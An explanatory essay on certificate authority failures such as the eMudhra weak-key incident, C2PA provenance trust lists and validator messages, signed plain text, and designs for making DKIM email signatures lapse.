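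Entrust lost the browser makers' trust without a break-in. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new website certificates from Entrust, citing years of rule violations and unkept promises to improve. The change applied only to certificates issued after a cut-off date in November. Older ones continued to work until they expired, so Entrust's customers could move to another CA at their next renewal. Google could leave the older certificates in force because it had no reason to think they were false. With DigiNotar, a cut-off date would have left the intruder's certificates in force.

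### What eMudhra's weak keys were for

In October 2026 a researcher reported that anyone could work out the secret keys of eight intermediate CAs run by eMudhra, an Indian company. None of the keys was for signing pictures or other media. Helme (2026) reports in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that six were for issuing website certificates and two for issuing code-signing certificates. An attacker who could intercept somebody's connection could use the website keys to impersonate any site, and any attacker could use the other two to sign malware in the name of any software publisher.

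These were elliptic-curve keys. The secret key is a number d, and the public key is a point on a curve:

public key = d × G = G + G + … + G (d times)

Everyone uses the same starting point G, and "+" is a special kind of addition defined for the curve. Working back from the public key to d is impractical if d is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities. In eMudhra's keys, every d was below 256, and one was 4. An attacker could compute G, 2G, 3G and so on until the result matched the certificate, which would take at most 255 steps. Helme recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second.

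eMudhra created the keys on 30 April 2025. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's preliminary explanation that staff first generated good keys, then rehearsed encrypting and re-importing them because eMudhra planned to move them to data centres in the United States and Europe. A faulty script produced a second, weak set with the same labels, and eMudhra used that set for the certificates by mistake. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that the keys then passed two independent audits. A public key made from the private key d = 4 is a valid point on the curve, so it passes ordinary format checks.

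Mozilla's 2025 bug report *eMudhra* contained an earlier clue, recording that revocation lists from the same six website CAs had invalid signatures. eMudhra may have signed the lists with the good keys while the certificates contained the weak ones. Mozilla's tracker marks the problem as fixed, but the keys stayed in place for more than a year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | eMudhra creates the eight weak keys. |
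| May 2025 | Sectigo, another CA, signs certificates for the same keys. |
| 17 October 2026 | The researcher reports the flaw; Chrome and Firefox block the keys that day. |
| 19 October 2026 | Apple blocks them. |
| 20 October 2026 | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla removes the root above them from the list it shares with other software. |
| 22 October 2026 | eMudhra says it will leave the website certificate business. |

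*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that the researcher proved he knew the eight keys by signing a short message, "We have a problem here - Wayne", with each one. Jackson writes in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. eMudhra says it revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery.

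Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the keys rather than the individual certificates. Each key had two certificates, one from eMudhra and one from Sectigo, so blocking only eMudhra's would have left a valid chain through Sectigo. Mozilla had also relied on the fact that one key can have more than one certificate when it repaired Firefox's add-ons in 2019 by issuing a new certificate for an old key.

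eMudhra's chairman said that the flaw had led to no compromises or breaches. Nobody can know that. A thief who breaks into a CA may leave traces, but anyone could have computed these keys from public certificates without touching eMudhra's systems. There is better evidence for websites than for programs. Chrome accepts a website certificate only if a public log has recorded it, and no website certificates from these CAs ever appeared in the logs. Code-signing certificates have no such requirement. An eMudhra employee also wrote that all but one of the eight CAs had never gone into production, and the exception may well have been one of the two for code signing.

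### Who was harmed, and who was still exposed

The six website CAs had apparently issued no certificates, so blocking them didn't affect honest website owners. But the block protected only people whose software received it. Helme lists curl, Python, Java and other tools that download files and updates without a browser. By default, most of them use a list of root certificates saved on disk, ignore revocation and don't check the logs.

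For those tools, Jackson advised the operators of trust lists to block the eight intermediates if they could, and otherwise to consider removing the roots above them. Mozilla removed eMudhra's root from the list that it shares with other software, although Firefox no longer needed the change. This was broader than blocking the weak keys because it also affected websites with sound certificates under the same root. Those websites had to switch to another chain before users of other software with the new list could connect again.

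Even a removal takes effect in a product only when that product updates its copy of the list. Greig quotes Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype, who expects old software, forgotten containers and embedded devices to stay exposed the longest. eMudhra's own intermediate certificates weren't due to expire until April 2040.

Google later took separate action over eMudhra's other root, which had not signed the weak keys. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) says that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight keys. Google therefore decided that Chrome would reject certificates under this root if a public log first recorded them after 16 November 2026, but continue to accept earlier ones, much as it had done with Entrust.

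The date in this rule comes from the log, so a CA can't escape the cut-off by backdating a new certificate to October.

### C2PA's trust lists

A CA has to follow the Certificate Policy to join C2PA's trust list. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, an entry can be a root or intermediate certificate.

Whether C2PA lists a CA's root or an intermediate affects how much harm a removal does. If it lists the root, removing it disables everything under that root. If it lists only the intermediate that issues certificates for cameras, it can remove that intermediate without affecting the CA's other products. Listing several intermediates means maintaining a longer list, but eMudhra's case suggests that the extra work is worthwhile.

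Removing a CA from a trust list does more damage to pictures than to websites. When Mozilla removed eMudhra's root, the affected sites could get new certificates. The photo agency can't replace the certificates in pictures already in circulation, and a time-stamp doesn't help if the chain no longer reaches an entry on the list. If C2PA removed the agency's CA tomorrow, the picture from June 2025 would fail along with anything the CA certified afterwards.

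Attaching a start and end date to each entry allows a gentler response. Suppose the agency has renewed its certificate every year, and its CA, though never attacked, becomes as careless as Google judged Entrust to be. C2PA could remove the CA or give its entry an end date of 16 November 2026. If validators compare that date with the time-stamp in each record, a check in December gives these results:

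| Agency signed the picture in | CA removed | Entry ends on 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, with a time-stamp | Rejected | Accepted |
| October 2026, without a time-stamp | Rejected | Rejected |
| December 2026, with a time-stamp | Rejected | Rejected |

The October picture fails because the validator has only the current date to judge it by. Google's rule for Entrust was more lenient, since website certificates issued before the cut-off stayed usable afterwards. Applying that rule to signing certificates would require independent evidence of when a CA issued each one, like the evidence public logs provide for website certificates. An end date based on time-stamps needs no log, but the agency would have to switch to another CA by 16 November.

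An end date would not be enough if a CA's key were stolen or guessable. If eMudhra's weak keys had been on C2PA's list, an attacker could have issued a certificate in the agency's name in 2025, signed a forgery and obtained a genuine time-stamp for it. An end date in October 2026 would have left that forgery valid. Unless C2PA had some other record of which certificates were real, it would have had to remove the CA completely, and the genuine pictures would have stopped validating too.

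C2PA keeps a separate list of time-stamping authorities (TSAs), and removing one could affect customers of many CAs. Pictures time-stamped by that TSA would lose their evidence of when the signature existed. Pictures whose signing certificates had expired would fail validation, even though neither the signers nor their CAs had done anything wrong. A photographer may not know which TSA was used if the software picked it.

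The Content Authenticity Initiative says that with time-stamps, validators don't need to check online whether a certificate has been revoked. This advice doesn't account for forgeries that a thief signs with a stolen key and time-stamps before anyone notices the theft. If validators follow it, C2PA can still reject the forgeries through its trust list, but only by rejecting every picture signed with certificates from the same certificate authority.

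### A frozen list

C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026 and said it would make "no updates". The freeze was meant to keep new signers off the list, but taken literally, it also prevents C2PA from removing a signer whose key is stolen later. The certificate's expiry would not invalidate forgeries that the thief had already time-stamped.

Validators may continue to use the frozen interim list during the changeover if they distinguish its signers from those on the official list. In February 2026 the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool still used the interim list and was to move to the new ones "at some point". Removing a CA from the official list does not affect a tool's results until the tool starts using that list. C2PA can decide within a day that a CA is no longer trustworthy, as Google and Mozilla did, but Google and Mozilla also control the browsers that carry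 out their decisions.

C2PA also depends on others to report failures, because it doesn't see the pictures that cameras and AI services sign. Photographers and independent researchers found the flaws in Nikon's and Google's products. Reporting a flaw to C2PA makes sense if it can respond proportionately. Removing a CA with millions of legitimate signatures may do too much harm, which weakens the threat of removal and gives a careless CA some protection. Browser makers have the same problem with large CAs, though those CAs' customers can at least replace their certificates.

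### Publishers outside the list

A trust list also shuts out honest signers. If a village newspaper issues itself a certificate, validators will treat its photographs the same way as an impostor's. To be accepted, it would need a product that meets C2PA's security requirements and a certificate from a listed CA, which is a lot of work for a small organisation.

A newspaper could use a camera or editing program already on C2PA's list of conforming products, but the provenance record would then identify the product and not the newspaper. Separate lists for news organisations can solve this problem for broadcasters and large papers. They are less suited to social networks made up of thousands of independent servers, many run by clubs, universities or groups of friends.

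In October 2025 the software developer Tim Bray proposed that such servers sign with the certificates that already secure their web pages. When a user uploaded a picture, the server would, with the user's agreement, add the account name and time of arrival to a C2PA record and sign them together with the picture. A reader's software could check the server's certificate using the root certificates already on the phone or computer, so no new authority would have to approve the server. The record would be evidence only that a certain account posted the picture, not that the picture was true or that a camera took it.

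This would let in almost everyone, since any website can get a free certificate. But website certificates will be limited to 47 days from 2029, so most pictures would outlast theirs within weeks. Bray proposes that the validator compare the certificate's dates with the date of signing instead of today's date. As with any C2PA record, that works only if a trusted time-stamp supplies the signing date. Website CAs can also drop revocations of expired certificates, so a reader in 2030 might be unable to find out that somebody had stolen the server's key in 2026.

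Bray also dismisses the objection that a CA issued the certificate for another purpose, arguing that the mathematics works regardless. But limiting a key to one purpose limits the damage when it fails. eMudhra's six weak website keys couldn't be used to forge provenance records, because C2PA validators don't accept website certificates. Under Bray's proposal, anyone could have used them to sign a fake photograph in the name of the BBC's website. Validators could reduce this risk by requiring, as Chrome does, that the certificate appear in a public log.

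It would be better if each server created a separate key for pictures and published it at a fixed address on its website. The web certificate would then prove only that the key came from that site, and the server could keep the signing key for longer than 47 days. In *Combating the Effects of Cyber-Psychosis*, Thomson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that web encryption protects data only in transit. They propose a related approach, which secures pictures and other files with keys published through the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, which has its own signatures.

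Both approaches give the power to withdraw trust back to the key owner. The village newspaper could replace a stolen key by changing one file or one directory entry, without asking a CA or C2PA. It would also face the same problems as PGP, because somebody has to preserve the old keys and readers need to be able to tell a retired key from a stolen one. If the newspaper closed and let its domain name lapse, whoever bought the name could publish a new key and sign pictures as the newspaper.

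## What the viewer is told when a check fails

Expiry dates, revocations and trust lists affect viewers only through what an application shows them, which may be an icon, a warning or nothing. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification defines dozens of status codes for validators, but few viewers will see them. Applications reduce the codes to a short message, so pictures that fail for very different reasons can get the same message.

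### The possible results

C2PA's display guidance for developers (version 2.2) defines three grades of provenance record. A record is well-formed if the picture matches its hash and the statements follow C2PA's rules. It is valid if the signature also passes, and trusted if the signer is also on a trust list that the application supports. A validator can also reject the record or find that the file has none. It finds none whether nobody signed the picture or somebody removed the record.

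A viewer could easily confuse four situations:

| Situation | Code in version 2.3 | Overall result in Adobe's library | An accurate message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody altered the picture | *assertion.dataHash.mismatch* | Invalid | This file doesn't match its record. |
| The certificate expired and there is no time-stamp | *claimSignature.outsideValidity* | Invalid | The file matches its record, but the signing date can't be confirmed. |
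| The CA revoked the certificate | *signingCredential.ocsp.revoked* | Invalid | The issuer has withdrawn this signer's certificate. |
| The validator didn't check for revocation | *signingCredential.ocsp.skipped* | Trusted | The record passed, but the certificate may have been withdrawn. |

The third column comes from the code of version 0.85.2, which has only three overall results: invalid, valid and trusted. Developers can still read the individual codes and show more detail. If they display only the overall result, an archivist checking an old but unaltered photograph will see the same word as someone checking a doctored one. A skipped revocation check doesn't change the overall result, because the library ignores informational codes when working it out.

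An untrusted signer is the only failure the library allows in a "valid" record. An impostor could set up a homemade CA, issue a certificate in the photo agency's name and sign a fake, and the library would report the record as valid. It would report the agency's own picture from June 2025 as invalid if it had no time-stamp, because the certificate has expired. This follows C2PA's definitions, but few viewers would guess that "valid" doesn't mean the signer's identity has been confirmed.

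Web browsers distinguish expired certificates from revoked ones more clearly than C2PA validators do. Chrome usually lets people click past a warning about an expired certificate, but if it detects that a certificate authority has revoked the certificate, it blocks the page and gives the reason. Like C2PA validators, it shows nothing when it hasn't checked for revocation.

### What C2PA advises developers to show

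Under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, applications should not display information from a record that isn't valid. If they do, they must warn viewers that the record isn't valid and that the information shouldn't be attributed to the signer.

For an unknown signer, the display guidance suggests that an application could say "The identity of the signer can't be verified". For a record that isn't well-formed, the application should show nothing or a general message that there is a problem. The guidance gives an expired certificate as an example of a record that is well-formed but not valid, but it suggests no message for this case. Its passage on these categories doesn't mention revocation.

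The guidance also contradicts itself about the most common failure. Suppose somebody brightens a signed photograph in a program that doesn't support C2PA. In one passage, C2PA treats the record as well-formed and suggests displaying it with the warning "These Content Credentials contain incomplete provenance". But the edit changes the picture's hash, so the record is no longer well-formed by the guidance's own definition, and C2PA recommends hiding it in a later passage. A developer who followed the first passage would show the camera's details beside an altered picture. A forger could exploit that, since the validator can't distinguish a brighter sky from an added person. The suggested warning is also milder than the two that version 2.3 requires.

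The guidance also suggests that developers consider warning people when a record has no trusted time-stamp. Such warnings would prevent some failures. If the photo agency had seen one in June 2025, it would have had almost nine months to add a time-stamp before its certificate expired.

### Lapsed AI labels and false photographs

Suppose Fabrikam signed its synthetic picture without a time-stamp, and its certificate expires on 1 March 2027. From the next day, a website that follows version 2.3 will stop showing the record, including the accurate statement that a model made the picture, so visitors will see an unlabelled picture. C2PA's guidance warns of the "implied truth effect", in which labels on some AI content lead people to believe that unlabelled content is real. The term comes from experiments with news headlines, where warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe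 false ones without warnings.

If someone signs a synthetic picture with a stolen camera key, viewers still see the false statement that a camera took it, even after the key is revoked. This happens because most validators don't check for revocation, as the Nikon case showed. Expiry also helps people pass off synthetic pictures as real, because it removes true labels that identify them as AI-generated.

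After a certificate expires, applications could reduce the first problem by hiding "captured with a camera" but still showing "made with AI", with a note that they can't confirm the date. Someone trying to hide the use of AI would have removed the record, so an AI label that is still attached is probably true. Version 2.3 allows this if the application adds the two warnings, but telling viewers not to attribute the label to Fabrikam gives them much less reason to believe it.

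The exception is a real photograph that somebody wants to discredit. A thief with Fabrikam's key could take a genuine picture of a minister accepting a bribe, replace its record and sign it as the output of Fabrikam's model. The minister's supporters could point to a correct signature from a well-known AI company. If Fabrikam's CA revoked the certificate, validators that checked for revocation would reject the label, but the copy would still have no evidence that it was a photograph. According to Young and colleagues, the only trustworthy defence against claims that a real picture is fake is a digital signature on the original. They suggest that photographers might one day store their records in a shared system, where a checker could find the earlier record.

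### Removing a revoked record

If validators started checking for revocation, a forger with a revoked record could remove it by taking a screenshot of the image. The fake would lose its false provenance, but the viewer would see an ordinary unsigned picture instead of a warning. An application that shows a red alert for a revoked record and nothing for a missing one gives forgers a good reason to remove the record.

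Unsigned pictures are too common for a missing signature to be suspicious. Goedecke's *C2PA only works if everything is signed* cites figures from FotoForensics, a picture-analysis site run by Krawetz. The site receives about a dozen signed pictures a week, or roughly 600 of the 900,000 it processes a year (one in 1,500), and nearly all the signed ones are AI-generated. People tend to use such a site for pictures they already doubt, so its share may not be typical, but signed photographs would still be rare if the true figure were ten times higher.

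Honest people's pictures can also lack provenance records. Goedecke reports that Facebook's messaging service removes the records from pictures, and that the Pixel 10 is the only phone that signs photographs by default. He concludes that C2PA will be useful only when every camera signs and every social network keeps the records, which he expects to take years and probably more regulation.

Wider adoption of provenance records would make it harder to pass off a fake by removing its record, but it would also hurt people without the right equipment. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of media without records, including footage from citizens who film human rights abuses on whatever device they have. They suggest that validators may need to state explicitly that they can't establish where such a file came from.

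### When validators disagree

A viewer who doubts one validator can try another, but the second may give a different answer. Golaszewski and colleagues tested several widely used tools and found that their results could differ on whether a picture was valid and whether AI had made it. Their main example is the Nikon image on which two conforming tools, Inspect and Verifieddit, gave opposite results.

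They argue that conforming validators should agree if they use the same version of the specification and the same trust lists. They don't say in their summary whether Inspect and Verifieddit used the same ones. If the lists differed, or only one tool checked for revocation, both could have followed C2PA's rules, but the viewer would still have two opposite answers and no explanation for either.

Golaszewski and colleagues blame missing version information, overly permissive rules and the conformance programme. They say that the programme sets no security requirements for validators, relies largely on companies' own statements, and doesn't examine how a product works or its source code. The Content Authenticity Initiative, however, says that a conforming validator "produces correct validation results". Applicants sign a legal agreement and answer staff questions about the documents they submit.

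These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Content Authenticity Initiative refers to a list of requirements for validators, so the programme has some, but it mentions security requirements only for products that create records. Its description of the application process includes no product testing. C2PA could settle much of this dispute by testing every applicant's validator on the same set of files, including one altered picture, one with an expired certificate and one with a revoked certificate, and publishing the results.

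C2PA (2025) says that Content Credentials show only whether provenance information is well-formed and free from tampering, not whether it is true. That is a fair reply to people who expect the system to detect lies, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that tools gave conflicting results even on whether the information was well-formed and untampered. Young and colleagues at Microsoft accept part of the criticism. They say C2PA must make sure certificates reflect a product's real security, trust lists need regular updates after incidents, and C2PA should promote intensive testing by people who try to break the system.

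### Which results deserve confidence

Young and colleagues also worked out when a validator should be confident in a result. They considered pictures that have a C2PA record, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint, which here means a number that stays the same after small changes to the picture. The fingerprint and the watermark both lead to a copy of the record in an online store. Allowing for attacks and errors, they found 60 possible combinations of results, of which 20 deserve high confidence. These 20 depend on one of two conditions:

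- The attached record passes validation and its hash matches the picture (16 combinations).
- The attached record is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash does match (four combinations).

In the other 40, the validator may have found only a similar picture, an edited version, or nothing. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping weaker evidence for forensic investigators, who are less likely to misread it.

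Young and colleagues' table lists only three outcomes for the attached record: present with a matching hash, present without one, and missing. It has no outcome for an expired or revoked certificate. If a thief signed a synthetic picture with a stolen camera key and the validator missed the theft, the result would count as high confidence even if it found no watermark or matching fingerprint. They limit their analysis to content created and signed online in a secure environment, where such a theft is less likely. In a separate example with a stolen certificate, they say a good validator would catch the fake if somebody had discovered and reported the theft.

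Showing only high-confidence results would prevent many misunderstandings, but expired, revoked and missing records would look the same to the public. Even an accurate AI label would disappear when its certificate expired.

A watermark can sometimes expose a false record without any revocation. For *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and added a watermark identifying them as synthetic. They then signed copies with a record that described an edit in a photo program and did not mention AI. The signature and the watermark each passed their own test, although they implied different origins. A program that compared the two correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including copies that had been compressed, cropped or degraded like a screenshot. The team knew of no deployed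 tool that made this comparison.

The perfect score came from an easy test. The researchers had added the watermark themselves and knew what to look for, while a careful forger would try to remove it first. The researchers also signed with certificates from their own CA, which a validator using C2PA's trust list would flag. A strict validator might also reject the false record printed in the paper, because it contains only an "edited" action and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification requires a "created" or "opened" one. A thief with a real camera key would avoid the last two problems, but comparing the watermark with the signed record would still catch a thief who forgot to remove the watermark.

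### How people respond to security messages

For *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted email with PGP 5.0, which reviewers had praised as easy to use. Only four succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted, and seven at first encrypted it with their own public keys instead of the recipients'. PGP also rated every key for both "validity" and "trust", two words that C2PA now uses for different grades of record. The study mainly tested sending messages, which is harder than reading a label, but it gives reason not to expect ordinary users to learn a system's technical vocabulary.

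Browsers also warn people when a website's certificate fails a check. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported that people clicked through 70% of these warnings in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox. The design of a warning therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the two browsers' users also differed.

Signs that a check had passed worked even less well. Browsers used to show a company's name beside the address if its site had an extended-validation certificate. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll legally registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate, so browsers showed the same name for his site as for the payments company Stripe. Google found that people behaved no differently when the name was missing, and Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar in 2019. In a 2021 study by Google, only 11% of participants correctly understood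 the padlock, which shows that a connection is encrypted, not that the site is honest. Chrome replaced it with a neutral settings icon in 2023.

Chrome has instead marked unencrypted pages "Not secure" since 2018, when most page visits were already encrypted and the warning was therefore rare enough to be informative. C2PA's guidance partly follows this approach. It recommends warnings when a record fails, and under it a successful record needs no mark beyond the usual icon. But applications can't yet put a warning on every unsigned picture, because nearly all pictures are unsigned. The guidance also recommends the words "Signed by" and a name, which could mislead people in the same way as Carroll's certificate if two companies had similar names.

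*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), by Kevin Feng, Nick Ritchie and colleagues, reports the most relevant experiment on provenance labels. The researchers showed social media posts with provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often made participants more doubtful of deceptive media, especially when it revealed that several images had been combined. But when the information appeared as incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest media, because they confused the reliability of the provenance record with that of the media itself.

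An expired certificate could therefore do more harm than no record. A viewer who sees "invalid" on the agency's old photograph may conclude that the photograph is fake, when the validator only failed to confirm the date. Feng and colleagues didn't test separate messages for expiry, revocation and tampering, so it's unclear how much rewording the message would help. C2PA's guidance still lists user research as an open issue.

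### What platforms and browsers show

Social networks display provenance in very different ways. Young and colleagues created an image with Microsoft Designer on 17 February 2026, signed it with Content Credentials and posted it on five of them:

| Platform | What viewers saw in the February 2026 example |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | A Content Credentials icon, added automatically, with details on selection |
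| Facebook and Instagram | An "AI info" label after the uploader chose to add it |
| TikTok | An AI label after the uploader disclosed the use of AI |
| YouTube | An AI label after the uploader chose to add it, with more in the video's details |

In four of the five examples, the label depended on the uploader's declaration. Such a label doesn't disappear when a certificate expires, but someone who wants to deceive viewers won't add it. The screenshots don't show what each platform does with an expired or revoked certificate.

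Some of this has changed in 2026. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that in July TikTok announced it was joining C2PA's steering committee, expanding its detection of AI content and adding a section to its app to teach users about such content. Google's Android messaging app has also begun to display provenance, as YouTube already did for some videos shot with a camera.

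Browsers check websites' certificates, but a valid certificate doesn't authenticate the pictures on the page. In January 2026 Young and colleagues wrote that they expected C2PA support to grow over time in products including browsers. For now, a viewer who wants to check a picture on an ordinary web page usually has to save it and open it in a separate validator such as Verify, which works only if the website hasn't removed the record.

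From 1 January 2027, California's law will require large platforms to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep it when technically feasible, and let users inspect it. They must also tell users when the data "reliably indicates" that AI made or substantially altered something, or that a camera or recorder captured it. Young and colleagues worry that this could lead platforms to display ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. Their summary of the law includes no rule for expired or revoked certificates, so platforms may have to decide for themselves whether a record that fails for either reason is still reliable enough to show.

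## Signed text and signatures meant to lapse

People normally share a signed picture as a file, which can hold a provenance record alongside the pixels. They often share text without a file, for example by pasting a paragraph from a web page into a message, which transfers only the characters. A PDF or Word document can hold a record much as a JPEG does, but copying the words out doesn't copy the record.

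Text also changes in ways few people would call editing. An email program breaks long lines, a word processor turns straight quotation marks into curly ones, and a reporter quotes one sentence out of forty. Each change produces a different hash. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) concludes that digitally signed metadata can't be forged but is easy to remove and works only in formats richer than plain text.

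### Records in invisible characters

C2PA added a method for plain text in version 2.3. It uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally tell software which form of the preceding character to display, such as the colour or the black-and-white version of a symbol. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. The signing software can therefore turn each byte b of the record into one invisible character (the character numbers are hexadecimal):

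b from 0 to 15: character FE00 + b

b from 16 to 255: character E0100 + (b − 16)

The software puts the whole run at the end of the text, after a short label that helps validators find it. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, each selector takes three or four bytes, so a 10 KB record can add 40 KB to a two-line statement.

To check the text, a validator removes the record, converts the rest to a standard form and hashes it. The conversion is necessary because Unicode has two ways to write some letters, such as é, and programs differ in which they use. It doesn't undo changes to line breaks or quotation marks. If the photo agency signed a three-paragraph statement this way, copying it would have these results:

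| What a reader does | Does the record arrive? | Does the hash match? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies everything into a program that keeps invisible characters | Yes | Yes |
| Copies everything into a program that removes them | No | – |
| Quotes the first paragraph | No | – |
| Quotes the last paragraph and the invisible characters after it | Yes | No |
| Copies everything into a program that changes the quotation marks | Yes | No |

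A reader who quotes the last paragraph accurately gets the same failure as one who changes a word in it.

Version 2.4 offers alternatives to invisible characters. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists two: a visible block inside a comment, for source code and similar files, and a tag in the head of a web page. Encypher wrote C2PA's text specification and sells signing services. According to another software library, *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, version 2.4 recommends the invisible characters only where no other method is feasible. But both alternatives put the record in a part of the file that readers don't normally copy.

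The people who maintain Unicode dislike the invisible method. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, argue that it uses valid characters but breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors, though they accept that it probably won't disrupt searching or display. After a long discussion of fragility, security and conformance, the Unicode Technical Committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and planned to clarify which uses of the selectors break the rules (Unicode Consortium, *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186*, 2026). A program that then removed the misplaced selectors would also remove the provenance record.

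### Email signatures and archived keys

Mail providers have signed text on a huge scale for years, but for a different purpose. Spammers could put anyone's address on a message, so providers adopted DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which lets a receiving server check which domain a message came from. Suppose Alice has an account at example.org and writes to Bob:

1. Her provider has already made a key pair and published the public key in the domain name system, at an address that includes a label for that key.
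2. When Alice sends the message, the provider's server hashes the body and signs the hash together with headers such as the sender, date and subject. It adds the signature, the domain and the key's label to the message.
3. Bob's server looks up the public key, hashes the body again and tests the signature.
4. The server uses the result to filter spam, then delivers the message, usually with the signature still attached.

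signature = Sign(provider's secret key, [sender, date, subject, …, H(body)])

DKIM tolerates some reflowing because the provider can choose a mode that ignores most changes in spacing. The signature shows that the provider's server sent the message, but it doesn't show that Alice typed it, since an administrator or anyone with her password could have sent it.

DKIM has no certificates. When a provider replaces a key, it can withdraw the old one by deleting it from the directory. An ordinary lookup then finds nothing, and the check fails. An old email signed with that key can be verified only if someone saved the key. A C2PA record contains the signer's certificate, which includes the public key, so a validator in 2046 will still have it.

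People do save old public keys. In 2020, journalists doubted the origin of files said to come from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, a son of the presidential candidate Joe Biden. The recipients of the files gave one email from 2015 to the security researcher Robert Graham. Google had signed it with a key that it used from 2012 to 2016 and had since retired, but copies of the public key survived elsewhere, and the signature matched.

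This was strong evidence that Google's server had signed that message, with that text and those headers. It didn't authenticate anything else on the laptop. The archived key also needed independent confirmation, since a forger could make a new key pair and present the public half as Google's. That is easy to rule out for a large provider, because genuine messages in unrelated people's mailboxes should verify with the same key.

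The practice was already established by then. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2021) describes how WikiLeaks used DKIM in 2016 to authenticate mail stolen from the Democratic National Committee and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. The Associated Press has published a tool for such checks.

### Publishing the secret key on purpose

A DKIM signature is needed only until the message arrives, normally within minutes or hours, but it can be verified for as long as somebody has the public key. Jon Callas, one of DKIM's original authors, has called this an unintended design flaw. In an online discussion, a person who claimed to be another original author called it a happy accident that helps companies investigate misconduct.

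In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green asked Google to replace its DKIM keys every few weeks and publish each secret key after retiring it. Anyone could then forge a signed message from any Gmail user in that period, so a valid signature on a stolen email would no longer prove that the email was authentic. DKIM already allows an expiry date, but that doesn't have the same effect, because a journalist or blackmailer can ignore the date and still verify the signature.

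Email signatures once lost their value by accident. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris showed that Google and several other companies were signing with 512-bit keys, which he could crack within hours on rented computers. The providers moved to longer keys, which stopped the forgeries and also made the signatures on stolen mail credible for many years.

Large providers had reason to hesitate, since publishing a secret key looks like a security failure. But operators of smaller servers can do it easily with dkim-rotate, a tool released by diziet (2023, *DKIM*) that automatically replaces the keys and publishes the old ones.

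Specter and colleagues wanted signatures to lapse much sooner, after about 15 minutes. Replacing the key in the public directory that often would be impractical, because other servers keep old copies of directory entries and operators often make the changes by hand. Their design, KeyForge, leaves one public key in place for years. The server uses a master key to derive many short-lived signing keys, arranged in a tree. Suppose the tree has a branch for each month, a smaller branch for each day and a key for each quarter of an hour. The server signs with the current quarter-hour's key and publishes it once the delay has passed. After a 30-day month, it can replace the 2,880 published keys with that month's key, from which anybody can derive them. In tests, KeyForge signed faster than DKIM with 2048-bit RSA keys and used 42% less bandwidth per message.

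A second design, TimeForge, has a time-stamping service make signatures lapse. If t is the time of sending and Δ is the delay, each email carries a proof of this statement, without revealing which half is true:

the sender signed this message, or whoever made this proof had a time-stamp later than t + Δ

When the email arrives, no such time-stamp exists, so the sender must have signed. After the delay, anyone can get one, so anyone could have made the proof.

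Neither design protects mail from a thief who is reading it as it arrives. The thief can publish each message at once, or get a trusted time-stamp on it before the key becomes public. Specter and colleagues show that stopping this requires extra communication between the servers. Their enhanced versions let anyone with access to a mailbox request forged messages addressed to it. A thief could then prove access to the account, but not that any particular email was real. Specter and colleagues still consider plain KeyForge the most realistic design to deploy, because the extra communication makes the enhanced versions slower and more complex.

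### Privacy and the archive

The argument for letting signatures lapse is that users never asked for proof that their emails are genuine. A thief who guesses Alice's password gets that proof along with her emails, which makes them more useful for blackmail. If Alice wants a message to bind her, she can sign it separately, for instance with PGP. Specter and colleagues want to make it harder to authenticate a million stolen emails automatically. They don't try to stop reporters from confirming a document by interviewing people or comparing details.

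Critics of Green's proposal replied that nobody had shown that DKIM increases email theft, and that signatures also protect people from forged leaks. Some readers might go on trusting a valid signature after the key became public. A blackmailer could then invent an incriminating email and sign it with the published key, and the victim would have to explain to reporters why the signature doesn't prove the email is real.

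An archivist has a different objection, that old email becomes harder to verify. Suppose a state archive receives a dead minister's mailbox in 2046. With ordinary DKIM signatures and saved public keys, historians could check that nobody had altered the messages since the provider sent them. If the provider had published its secret keys, historians would have to rely on records of who had kept the mailbox. The ministry could have avoided this by time-stamping each message on arrival, before anyone else could forge the signature. It would have had weeks to do this under Green's schedule but only about 15 minutes under KeyForge, so the mail server would have had to do it automatically. I think this arrangement is reasonable for email, because public bodies can preserve evidence deliberately and private correspondents don't create it by accident.

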